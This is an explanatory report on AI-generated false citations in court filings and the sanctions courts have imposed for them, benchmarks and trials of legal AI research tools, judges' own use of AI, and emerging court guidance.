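Clients can lose far more than their lawyers do. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs over five months with 15 invented cases and eight false quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In December 2025 Judge Mark Clarke struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so they can't bring them again. He described the case as a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

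The money attracted the most attention, but only a small part of it was a fine. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* breaks down the total of $110,204.38 into a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees. The fine matches rates that the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had used shortly before, of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

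Clarke issued the orders in December 2025 and March 2026, and the case was still ongoing in October. NWSidebar says the client shared responsibility for the false material, so the client may not have been an innocent victim of a lawyer's mistake.

In other cases, the clients seem to have had less to do with the false citations. ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* describes an April 2026 case in which two people had accused their uncle of mismanaging their grandparents' trusts. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed their appeal because their lawyer had filled both briefs with misquoted and non-existent authorities. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, a judge entered a default judgment (a loss without a decision on the merits) against a defendant whose lawyer kept filing false citations and was evasive about them, according to the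 New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

People without a lawyer can lose just as much over false citations. Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals* reports that a man named Kotchka lost his appeal because no legal authority remained after the judges struck the false citations. He also has to pay the legal fees the other side incurred in dealing with them. In one California case in Charlotin's December sample, the amount recorded against a person without a lawyer was $64,235, more than four times the fine in *Couvrette*. The Oregon Supreme Court has also dismissed a petition because its supporting documents contained invented cases and quotations.

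It is hard to know how many of these people would have won with honest briefs. Invented cases often fill gaps where no real authority exists, so some of the arguments were probably weak. In *Whiting* the judges thought at least some real case law might have supported the appeal, although they ruled against it. They had no evidence that Whiting took part, so they did not sanction him. But they wrote that they could no longer trust his lawyers' briefs and now viewed their clients' cases with scepticism.

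### Whether larger penalties deter

The Sixth Circuit ordered Irion and Egli to pay $15,000 each, plus all of the other side's reasonable legal fees on appeal and double its costs. Bush reasoned in part that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", since the cases had continued. Some courts have gone beyond financial penalties. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from practising before it for six months over false citations in a murder case, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. She had also used AI to draft the order that denied the defendant a new trial.

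Bush's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because cases may be rising only because more people use AI or judges have become better at spotting false citations. If the number of filings written with AI tripled in a year and the number of bad ones doubled, the problem would seem to be getting worse even though the share of bad filings had fallen by a third. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many filings involve AI. The rising count also doesn't show how many cases there would have been without the fines, which may have prompted many lawyers to check their work and so kept them out of the database.

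The individual cases suggest some limits to deterrence. A fine can't deter someone who doesn't know about the risk. By August 2026 the problem had been in the news for three years, but Aarons still said he had not realised how often AI gets facts wrong, and one of the New Mexico justices asked him in disbelief whether he read anything about what was going on in the world. People who represent themselves are even less likely to keep up with rulings about lawyers, and most will never file another case.

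Punishment doesn't always deter the lawyer who received it either. Egli had received a public censure in 2017, and a federal court suspended Irion for five years in August 2025, while the two were still filing briefs in the appeals. Both penalties were for dishonesty towards a court, not for AI use. They are unusual, though, and most lawyers caught with false citations apologise.

Larger penalties probably do more to discourage cover-ups. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, where the sanctions totaled $59,500, the judge wrote that the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to discover and disclose the errors. If judges are consistently lenient with lawyers who admit a mistake at once, an honest lawyer has a good reason to correct the record before the other side spends months on the error. If they impose heavy fines for every false citation, even when the lawyer promptly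 admits it, a lawyer who finds one after filing may be tempted to keep quiet.

A better test of deterrence would take a random sample of filings from similar courts and compare them before and after one court raised its penalties. Researchers would have to check every citation in the sample, because a fall in reported cases could mean either that lawyers filed fewer false citations or that fewer were caught. Oregon would be a convenient place to start, since its penalties are set per false citation and lawyers there can work out roughly what each one will cost them.

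Raising the chance of getting caught may matter more than raising the fine. Most of the 50 December entries in Charlotin's database record no financial penalty, and many ended with a warning. Courts could check every citation automatically when someone files a brief, and reject the brief at once if a case doesn't exist. Charlotin has built a reference checker of this kind. Checking at filing would also help people without a lawyer, who could correct the mistake before it lost them the case. But the check would not show whether a real case supports the argument, and it would not have caught the invented witnesses in Sandoval's appeal.

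## AI legal research tools and trials of lawyers who use AI

Some AI legal research tools search a database of real cases, which helps lawyers avoid citing invented ones. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell such tools and have advertised them as a remedy for hallucinations. The tools hallucinate less than a general chatbot that doesn't search a database, but their remaining errors can be harder to spot because a false statement may come with a link to a real judgment.

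### How a legal research tool writes an answer

These tools use RAG. To find sources for the LLM, the software converts the lawyer's question into numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for documents in the database with similar numbers.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that similar wording is a poor guide to which case matters, because a passage that closely matches the question may come from the wrong state or from a case that a higher court has since overruled. Their examples show several ways an answer can go wrong, and all come from 2024 versions of the tools.

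The search may find the wrong material. When researchers asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have identified before searching. The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It returned a real opinion by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff in that case was named William Luther.

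An AI legal research tool may present an overruled case as good law. Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, that let police search a car without a warrant when the driver couldn't produce identification. As support it cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled *Arturo D.* The link worked and the case was relevant, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have wrongly concluded that such searches were still lawful.

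The model may misstate a case's holding, the point of law that the court decided. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying fraud victims. In a dispute over the online game Second Life, it stated that a court had recognised players' full rights in what they created, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.

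An AI tool may also cite a real source that has little to do with the statement it is meant to support. When asked about the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which lets a court settle related claims together, Lexis+ AI instead described the "clean hands" doctrine, which denies help to someone who has acted in bad faith, and cited a case that discusses only clean hands.

Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source closely to find them. Doctors were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it, and the same may well be true of lawyers.

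In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases that Westlaw marks with a red flag but left the text that relied on them. Without the citation, a lawyer would not see the warning flag and would find the false statement harder to check.

### The first systematic test

To measure how often these errors occur, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to the three tools and to GPT-4 between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't favour ones they knew caused mistakes. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice materials. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption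 about the law.

The researchers graded every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. The same answer with no citation would count as incomplete.

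The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the other figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions overall, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions, and nearly half of the rest contained a hallucination. A tool can lower its overall rate by refusing more questions, so a buyer should also ask for the rate with incomplete answers and refusals excluded.

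Answer length probably explains part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that could be wrong, and a single false one was enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination. But a lawyer still has to find the false statement, and that takes longer in a longer answer.

The causes of the hallucinations also differed. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant cases but misread them. They contributed to 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, while poor retrieval contributed to 47%. A better language model would therefore help Westlaw's tool more, while Lexis+ AI would benefit more from better search. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so misreadings have probably become less common.

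### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext (2024), critics said that the study compared products that were not comparable, because Lexis+ AI searches case law while Ask Practical Law AI draws only on practical guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters made a similar complaint in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), saying that researchers should use its products for their intended purpose.

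The criticism of the comparison was fair, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible for the problem because it had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company granted access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research had about twice the hallucination rate of the tool the company had complained about.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed AI-Assisted Research to be about 90% accurate, based on how customers use it. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes the company as saying that two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. LexisNexis told Law360 reporter Steven Lerner that its internal research also showed a lower hallucination rate.

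The companies' figures and the study's could both be right if customers mostly ask easier questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones to test whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, as the advertising claimed. They say their rates do not estimate how often everyday queries go wrong. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. One hallucinated answer in six, even on hard questions, refutes the broader claim. Only the companies know what lawyers ask, so only they could measure the everyday rate.

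LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the results are more than two years old and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool just after the test. The rates are weak evidence about today's products, but the list of errors is still a useful guide to what a lawyer should check.

### AI tools compared with lawyers

Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025, compares AI tools with lawyers on the same questions, which Magesh and colleagues did not do. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, one of which Vals AI later dropped. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from a US firm answered them over two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI.

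At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%.

ChatGPT, which can search the web, was 80% accurate, about the same as the legal products. The legal products scored six points higher on average for their sources, which is an advantage for a lawyer writing a brief because she has to cite sources as well as get the law right. On questions involving more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points, and only ChatGPT's stayed level.

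The lawyers may have been better than their score indicates. They gave shorter answers, which could lose marks for leaving out part of the reference answer, and they had fewer zeros. Most of the questions seem to have been direct, with a single answer, as Mondaq points out, and a tool that does well on these may do worse on an open question. In an earlier Vals AI study of other legal tasks, AI tools beat lawyers at summarising documents, but lawyers were better at editing contracts and at research in company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

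The report's winning margins are hard to reconcile with its headline scores. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, their average margin was nine points. These margins imply that the AI products led by about 21 points overall, but their lead in the headline scores is only five to nine points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, and the headline scores are safer to quote.

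Companies could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Companies with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. The results don't include Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, so they can't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

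Thomson Reuters has since built its own language model, called Thomson. Hron and Schwarz (2026), who both work for the company, report in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* that it performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 across a range of legal and general tests. These scores suggest that misreadings like those of 2024 should be rarer, but they don't measure how often the finished product misstates a case.

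### *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a newer tool, Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentencing decision that treated him as a leader of the operation. The court had appointed Steven Howe to represent him at public expense. Howe's office had bought CoCounsel in August 2025, and the judges became suspicious when they saw that the file name of his main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

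The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them. The sources were real, and consisted of the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two Sixth Circuit decisions. The brief also misstated both decisions. It claimed that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed a longer sentence for a leading role, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony* the court did overturn such a sentence, but only because of how the lower court had counted the participants. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that Anthony had directed anyone, although he had admitted doing so.

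The judges ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited, and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. He admitted that a member of his staff had uploaded case documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. Howe worked on that draft for six hours but did not properly verify it, and did the same with the reply brief. Searching each source for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations in minutes.

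Both misstatements favoured Farris. A model asked to draft an argument for one side may tend to describe cases in that side's favour, although two examples are weak evidence of this. The court did not establish whether CoCounsel had retrieved the decisions and misread them or had written about them without retrieving the text. One case also cannot show how often the tool makes such errors.

In April 2026 the judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and ordered new briefs from a replacement. They also sent their opinion to the Kentucky bar, and to the court's chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. They gave Howe credit for his candour and for a 40-year career without discipline, but held that citing real cases did not excuse him. Citing Magesh and colleagues, they also held that lawyers must check AI output even when it comes from a trusted legal supplier.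 The errors delayed Farris's appeal, as invented cases have delayed other appeals.

### Trials with law students

Randomised trials show whether people do better legal work with AI more directly than tests of research tools, which measure the AI's answers, or *Farris*, which is a single case. The first trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), had law students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Sixty students each did four tasks, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

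Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and other researchers then tested two newer kinds of AI in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 working paper. They gave 127 law students six assignments each, such as analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments with Vincent AI (a legal RAG tool), two with o1-preview (a general reasoning model without retrieval) and two without AI. The table gives the results reported by LawNext (2025).

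| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, in four of six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the work handed in | 3 | 11 |

Work done with Vincent AI contained three hallucinations, compared with four in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, advertised this result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), saying that the tool hallucinated even less than human researchers. The difference between three and four is too small to support that claim. Even the difference between 11 and four could be due to chance. If hallucinations were equally likely with o1-preview and without AI, 15 of them would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. Retrieval probably does reduce hallucinations, given what other tests have found, but this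 trial is weak evidence for it.

The gains in quality are better supported, but came mostly from clearer, better organised writing. Unlike Vincent AI, o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, so a partner may overestimate the reliability of a polished memo.

Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota ran another trial, published in April 2026, with about 100 students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design. Students had 75 minutes to turn five sources into a summary of a legal rule. Half of the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. Then, without AI, all of them answered questions on the rule and applied it to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the result with Gemini.

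Students who used AI to write a summary did 50% to 70% better on it and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better when all the students then worked on a client's problem without AI. The researchers had expected them to do worse. Students could refer back to their own summaries, so a better summary may have given them a better starting point.

Revising memos with AI often improved weak ones but made some strong ones worse. A lawyer who runs careful work through an AI tool just before a deadline may therefore be making a mistake.

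The participants in all three trials were students working on unfamiliar topics, with no real client's case at stake. Experienced lawyers probably have less to gain. Schwarcz himself writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

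### When checking removes the time saved

Magesh and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawyers, who can check every statement and citation and lose much of the time saved, or skip the checks and neglect their duties. How much time they lose depends on the number of authorities and how thoroughly they check each one:

net saving = s × T − n × m

Here T is the time the work takes without AI, s is the share of that time AI saves, n is the number of authorities and m is the time it takes to check each one. Suppose a memo takes five hours (300 minutes) without AI and cites 12 authorities. Students using Vincent AI saved between 14% and 37% of their time, which would be 42 to 111 minutes on this memo. The checking times in the table are assumptions.

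| Check made on each authority | Total checking time | Net result at 14% saved | Net result at 37% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the case exists (2 minutes) | 24 minutes | 18 minutes saved | 87 minutes saved |
| Also find the quotation and read around it (5 minutes) | 60 minutes | 18 minutes lost | 51 minutes saved |
| Read the main parts and check for later rulings (15 minutes) | 180 minutes | 138 minutes lost | 69 minutes lost |

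AI no longer saves time once checking takes more than 3.5 minutes per authority at the lower saving, or 9.25 minutes at the higher one. With four authorities, the limits rise to 10.5 and almost 28 minutes. AI is therefore more likely to save time on a long document with few citations than on a brief with many.

The example may understate the time AI saves, because the students' recorded times may already include some checking. A lawyer who researches a memo herself has usually read the cases by the time she cites them, so her five hours include that reading. Part of the saving from AI can come from skipping the reading, but she would have to do it to check the memo properly.

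A more accurate tool shortens the work only if the lawyer checks less, because she can't tell in advance which citation is wrong. If each of the 12 citations has a 5% chance of being false or misdescribed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. At 1%, it is about 11%. If only one is wrong, checking four at random would miss it two times out of three.

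Software can do some of the checks, such as searching a case for the quoted words or showing whether a later court has overruled it, but a person had to read the decision to catch the misstated holding in *Washington*.

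## Judges who use AI

Judges have sanctioned many lawyers for filing AI output without checking it, and a few judges have made the same mistake in their own rulings. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some way. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false statements in them. Both judges later confirmed that someone on their staff had used AI, in reply to a senator's questions.

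### The Neals and Wingate orders

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, who said the company had lied about one of its drugs. Three weeks later CorMedix's lawyer sent the court a list of errors in his opinion, reported in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals had described three earlier decisions as favouring shareholders, when all three had dismissed the shareholders' claims. He had also quoted phrases that do not appear in the cases he cited, and attributed two statements to CorMedix and its chief executive that nobody had accused them of making. As in *Farris*, the errors on the list all helped one side.

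On July 20 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi paused a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. He did so with a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing. In a letter to Wingate, the committee's chair, Senator Grassley (2025), listed the order's errors: it named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, stated facts that the record did not support, and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

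Both judges replied in October 2025. The table summarises the letters from Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025).

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern, against an oral ban | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to draft from public documents in the case |
| Step skipped | The usual review, including citation checks | The usual review, including citation checks |
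| Changes made | A written ban and a stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

Both judges said their staff had posted an early draft by mistake. A law professor quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database said this raises the question of whether judges regularly publish draft opinions.

The intern had already broken the judge's oral ban and a law school policy, so putting the ban in writing may have little effect. A stricter review is better protection because it works even when nobody admits to using AI. Printing the cited cases, as Wingate requires, would expose an invented precedent, but the errors Grassley listed concerned parties, witnesses and the wording of a law. The second clerk will catch errors like these only by checking the draft against the case file.

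Wingate had at first called the errors "clerical" and said that no further explanation was warranted. Grassley objected that they were substantive. He also pointed out that, in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had made a lawyer explain false citations under oath. Wingate replied that by "clerical" he had meant failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. This is unconvincing for the four declarations, since judges use such sworn statements to decide whether an emergency order is justified.

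Both judges also removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Neals mentioned the withdrawn draft in a footnote to his final opinion, but Grassley complained that Wingate's corrected order did not mention the original. Leaving the original on the record, clearly marked as withdrawn, would have prevented confusion without hiding what had happened.

### How a ruling differs from a brief

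A lawyer's brief is only a request, and the other side can challenge it before the judge acts. The parties don't see a draft ruling, so the check by the judge and clerks is the last one before the ruling takes effect. Wingate's order stopped the state from enforcing a law before anyone outside his office had read the order.

The losing side has good reason to check a decision for errors, and found them within two days in Mississippi and about three weeks in New Jersey. But a lawyer may hesitate to accuse the judge who will decide the rest of the case, and a person without a lawyer may not notice the errors. Even CorMedix, which was represented by a large law firm, said it was not asking Neals to reconsider his decision.

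Lawyers in other cases can cite a ruling that contains errors. Shareholders in a different lawsuit had already cited Neals's opinion. After opponents pointed out some of the errors, the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. If nobody had noticed the errors, a careful lawyer who looked up the opinion would have found a real ruling with the false quotations in it. The errors would then have spread much as a wrong allergy entry does in a medical record.

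Invented cases can end up in a ruling even if the judge never uses AI. In a Georgia divorce case, Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to set aside the final judgment, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. Her husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in response, and the judge put two of them in the order rejecting her request (Freed, 2025, *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*). On June 30, 2025, the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and penalised the husband's lawyer (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*).

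Shahid did better than the man in the California dispute over a dog, whose own lawyer had put the invented cases in the proposed order. A judge who signs an order based on one side's brief should check the citations as carefully as those in a clerk's draft.

### Giving models a judge's task

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have tested how models decide cases, using experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges. In the first experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

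The case had four versions, in which precedent favoured either upholding or overturning the conviction and the defendant was either remorseful or openly scornful of the tribunal. The defendant's attitude should not affect the legal question. Thirty-one judges and 91 law students had decided the case earlier, and GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how often each group upheld the conviction when precedent favoured doing so.

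| | Scornful defendant | Remorseful defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 100% | 40% |
| Law students | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 100% |

The judges' percentages are rough because there were only about eight judges per version. But across all four versions, GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges were influenced by his character and not clearly by precedent. Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not make it more lenient towards the remorseful defendant.

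Some newer models did respond to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the clues because it worked partly from summaries. That doesn't fit their description of the experiment, in which the clues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full.

The second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman badly hurt in a friend's car was entitled to $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such awards. The judge had to decide which law applied. In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the rest, it was in South Dakota, whose flexible standard favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original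 researchers took that to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 chose the law the researchers considered correct in all 200 runs. The 61 judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance, but their choices were not random. The next table gives the share of judges who followed the law, again calculated from the paper's figures. Each cell has a range because the researchers also varied which party seemed more deserving.

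| | Law gives the full award | Law gives the capped award |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, firm rule | 75% to 100% | 33% to 100% |
| South Dakota, flexible standard | 54% to 75% | 18% to 33% |

Judges departed from the law mostly when following it would have cost the injured woman $500,000, especially when the standard gave them some discretion. Posner and Saran think many of them were trying to do justice.

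Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (92%), GPT-4o (90%), o4-mini (79%) and Llama 4 Maverick (75%). Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the parties' home state, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

The perfect scores show that the best models are consistent, but all 200 runs used versions of one dispute, with the facts already settled and the relevant law supplied. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Like a licensing exam, the experiment left out much of a judge's job, such as deciding which witness to believe.

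### Strict rule-following as a merit or a defect

Formalism is lawyers' term for following legal rules strictly. Its defenders argue that people can plan their lives only if judges apply the law as written, and that the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on whether the judge likes a party. Posner and Saran cite a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and the researchers estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

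Legal realists reply that judges have always bent rules to avoid unjust results, and that the public accepts the law partly for that reason. They can also question the 52% score, because Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has a single right answer. Some of the judges marked wrong may have weighed the facts differently. This objection doesn't apply to Wyoming's firm rule, but judges still followed that rule only about 77% of the time, averaged across the four versions.

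Posner and Saran's main argument against the models is that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case as law students did, and nobody would want students as judges. This argument is weak because students are not ready to be judges mainly for reasons the experiment didn't test, such as inexperience with witnesses and trials. GPT-4o's answer on a point of law isn't wrong just because students gave the same one.

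A better objection to the judges is that none of them mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions in the war crimes case. A party can't appeal against a reason the judge never gives. If fairness justifies departing from a rule, the judge can say so and let a higher court review it. But as Posner pointed out in an April 2026 lecture, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer either. He wants people to decide the close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

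### Research, word meanings and drafted decisions

Neals's ban covers both research and drafting, but other courts allow AI as an aid. D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* reports that the District of Columbia's courts let staff use it to support decisions but not to make them. In England, Lord Justice Birss said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT for a legal summary when drafting a judgment and found it "jolly useful" (Avery, 2026).

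A judge who knows the subject can quickly check an AI-generated summary. But *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for judges, warns that even an accurate summary may contain material that neither side has had a chance to answer. A judge could avoid this by summarising only documents already in the case, or by showing the parties anything new before relying on it.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, consulted AI in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), where one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a separate opinion, he disclosed this and suggested that judges looking for a word's ordinary meaning might consider doing the same, since models learn from huge amounts of everyday writing. The landscaping question did not decide the case.

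Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that such methods falsely promise objectivity. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* argued that a model's answers depend on arbitrary design choices and therefore do not show how an ordinary reader would understand a text. Answers can also change when someone repeats the question. Posner and Saran cite a test of hypothetical legal disputes in which some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions. A judge could ask several models many times and publish every answer, but a survey of people would give more direct evidence of what a word means to them.

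The most ambitious approach is to have AI draft the decision. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, has an AI arbitrator that does this, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft. This could make decisions faster and much cheaper. AI might also reduce some human errors. Before Bridget McCormack became head of the association, she was chief justice of Michigan, where she reviewed complaints that judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case (Feiner, *All rise for JudgeGPT*). A draft that covers every claim could help prevent such omissions.

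Arbitration is a sensible place to try AI-drafted decisions, because the parties agree to it and the result sets no precedent for anyone else. But courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision, so the arbitrator has to catch any errors in the draft. An arbitrator reading a polished draft may give up a correct view, as doctors sometimes did when shown wrong AI advice. Arbitrators who wrote down a provisional decision before reading the draft would more easily notice when it had changed their minds.

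### Official guidance

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. They have not published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution when using it on new legal questions. It also recommends that users check all AI output independently, remain accountable for the work, and consider whether to disclose that they used AI. A judge who does not disclose AI use therefore does not necessarily go against the guidance.

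InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, reports that a task force led by Judge Sidney Thomas has since identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, with further work possible within a year. Thomas also described some low-risk uses, such as the Ninth Circuit's use of AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of that court's appeals last year. Formal court rules about AI are progressing more slowly, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving a prominent project.

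England and Wales are more open than the US federal courts about judges' use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's public *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers how judges use AI, who oversees it, what safeguards apply and how the judiciary keeps its approach under review. A party who suspects that an English judge has misused AI can compare the judge's conduct with that statement, whereas a party in a US federal court has only the summary in the letter to Grassley, unless the judge or local court has published a policy.

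## Who answers for a decision informed by AI

US federal judges remain accountable for rulings they write with AI. Lawyers likewise answer to the court for their filings, and doctors answer to a medical board, and sometimes to a jury, for their treatments. US law also exempts some clinical software from regulation on the assumption that a doctor can check its advice. The companies that build the software have far fewer duties, so a lot depends on whether the professional's check catches errors.

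### What a lawyer's signature means

Under Rule 11, as given in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, anyone who presents a filing in a US federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up can hardly claim to have made such an inquiry. It is less clear what the rule requires of a lawyer who opened every case but missed one misstated holding.

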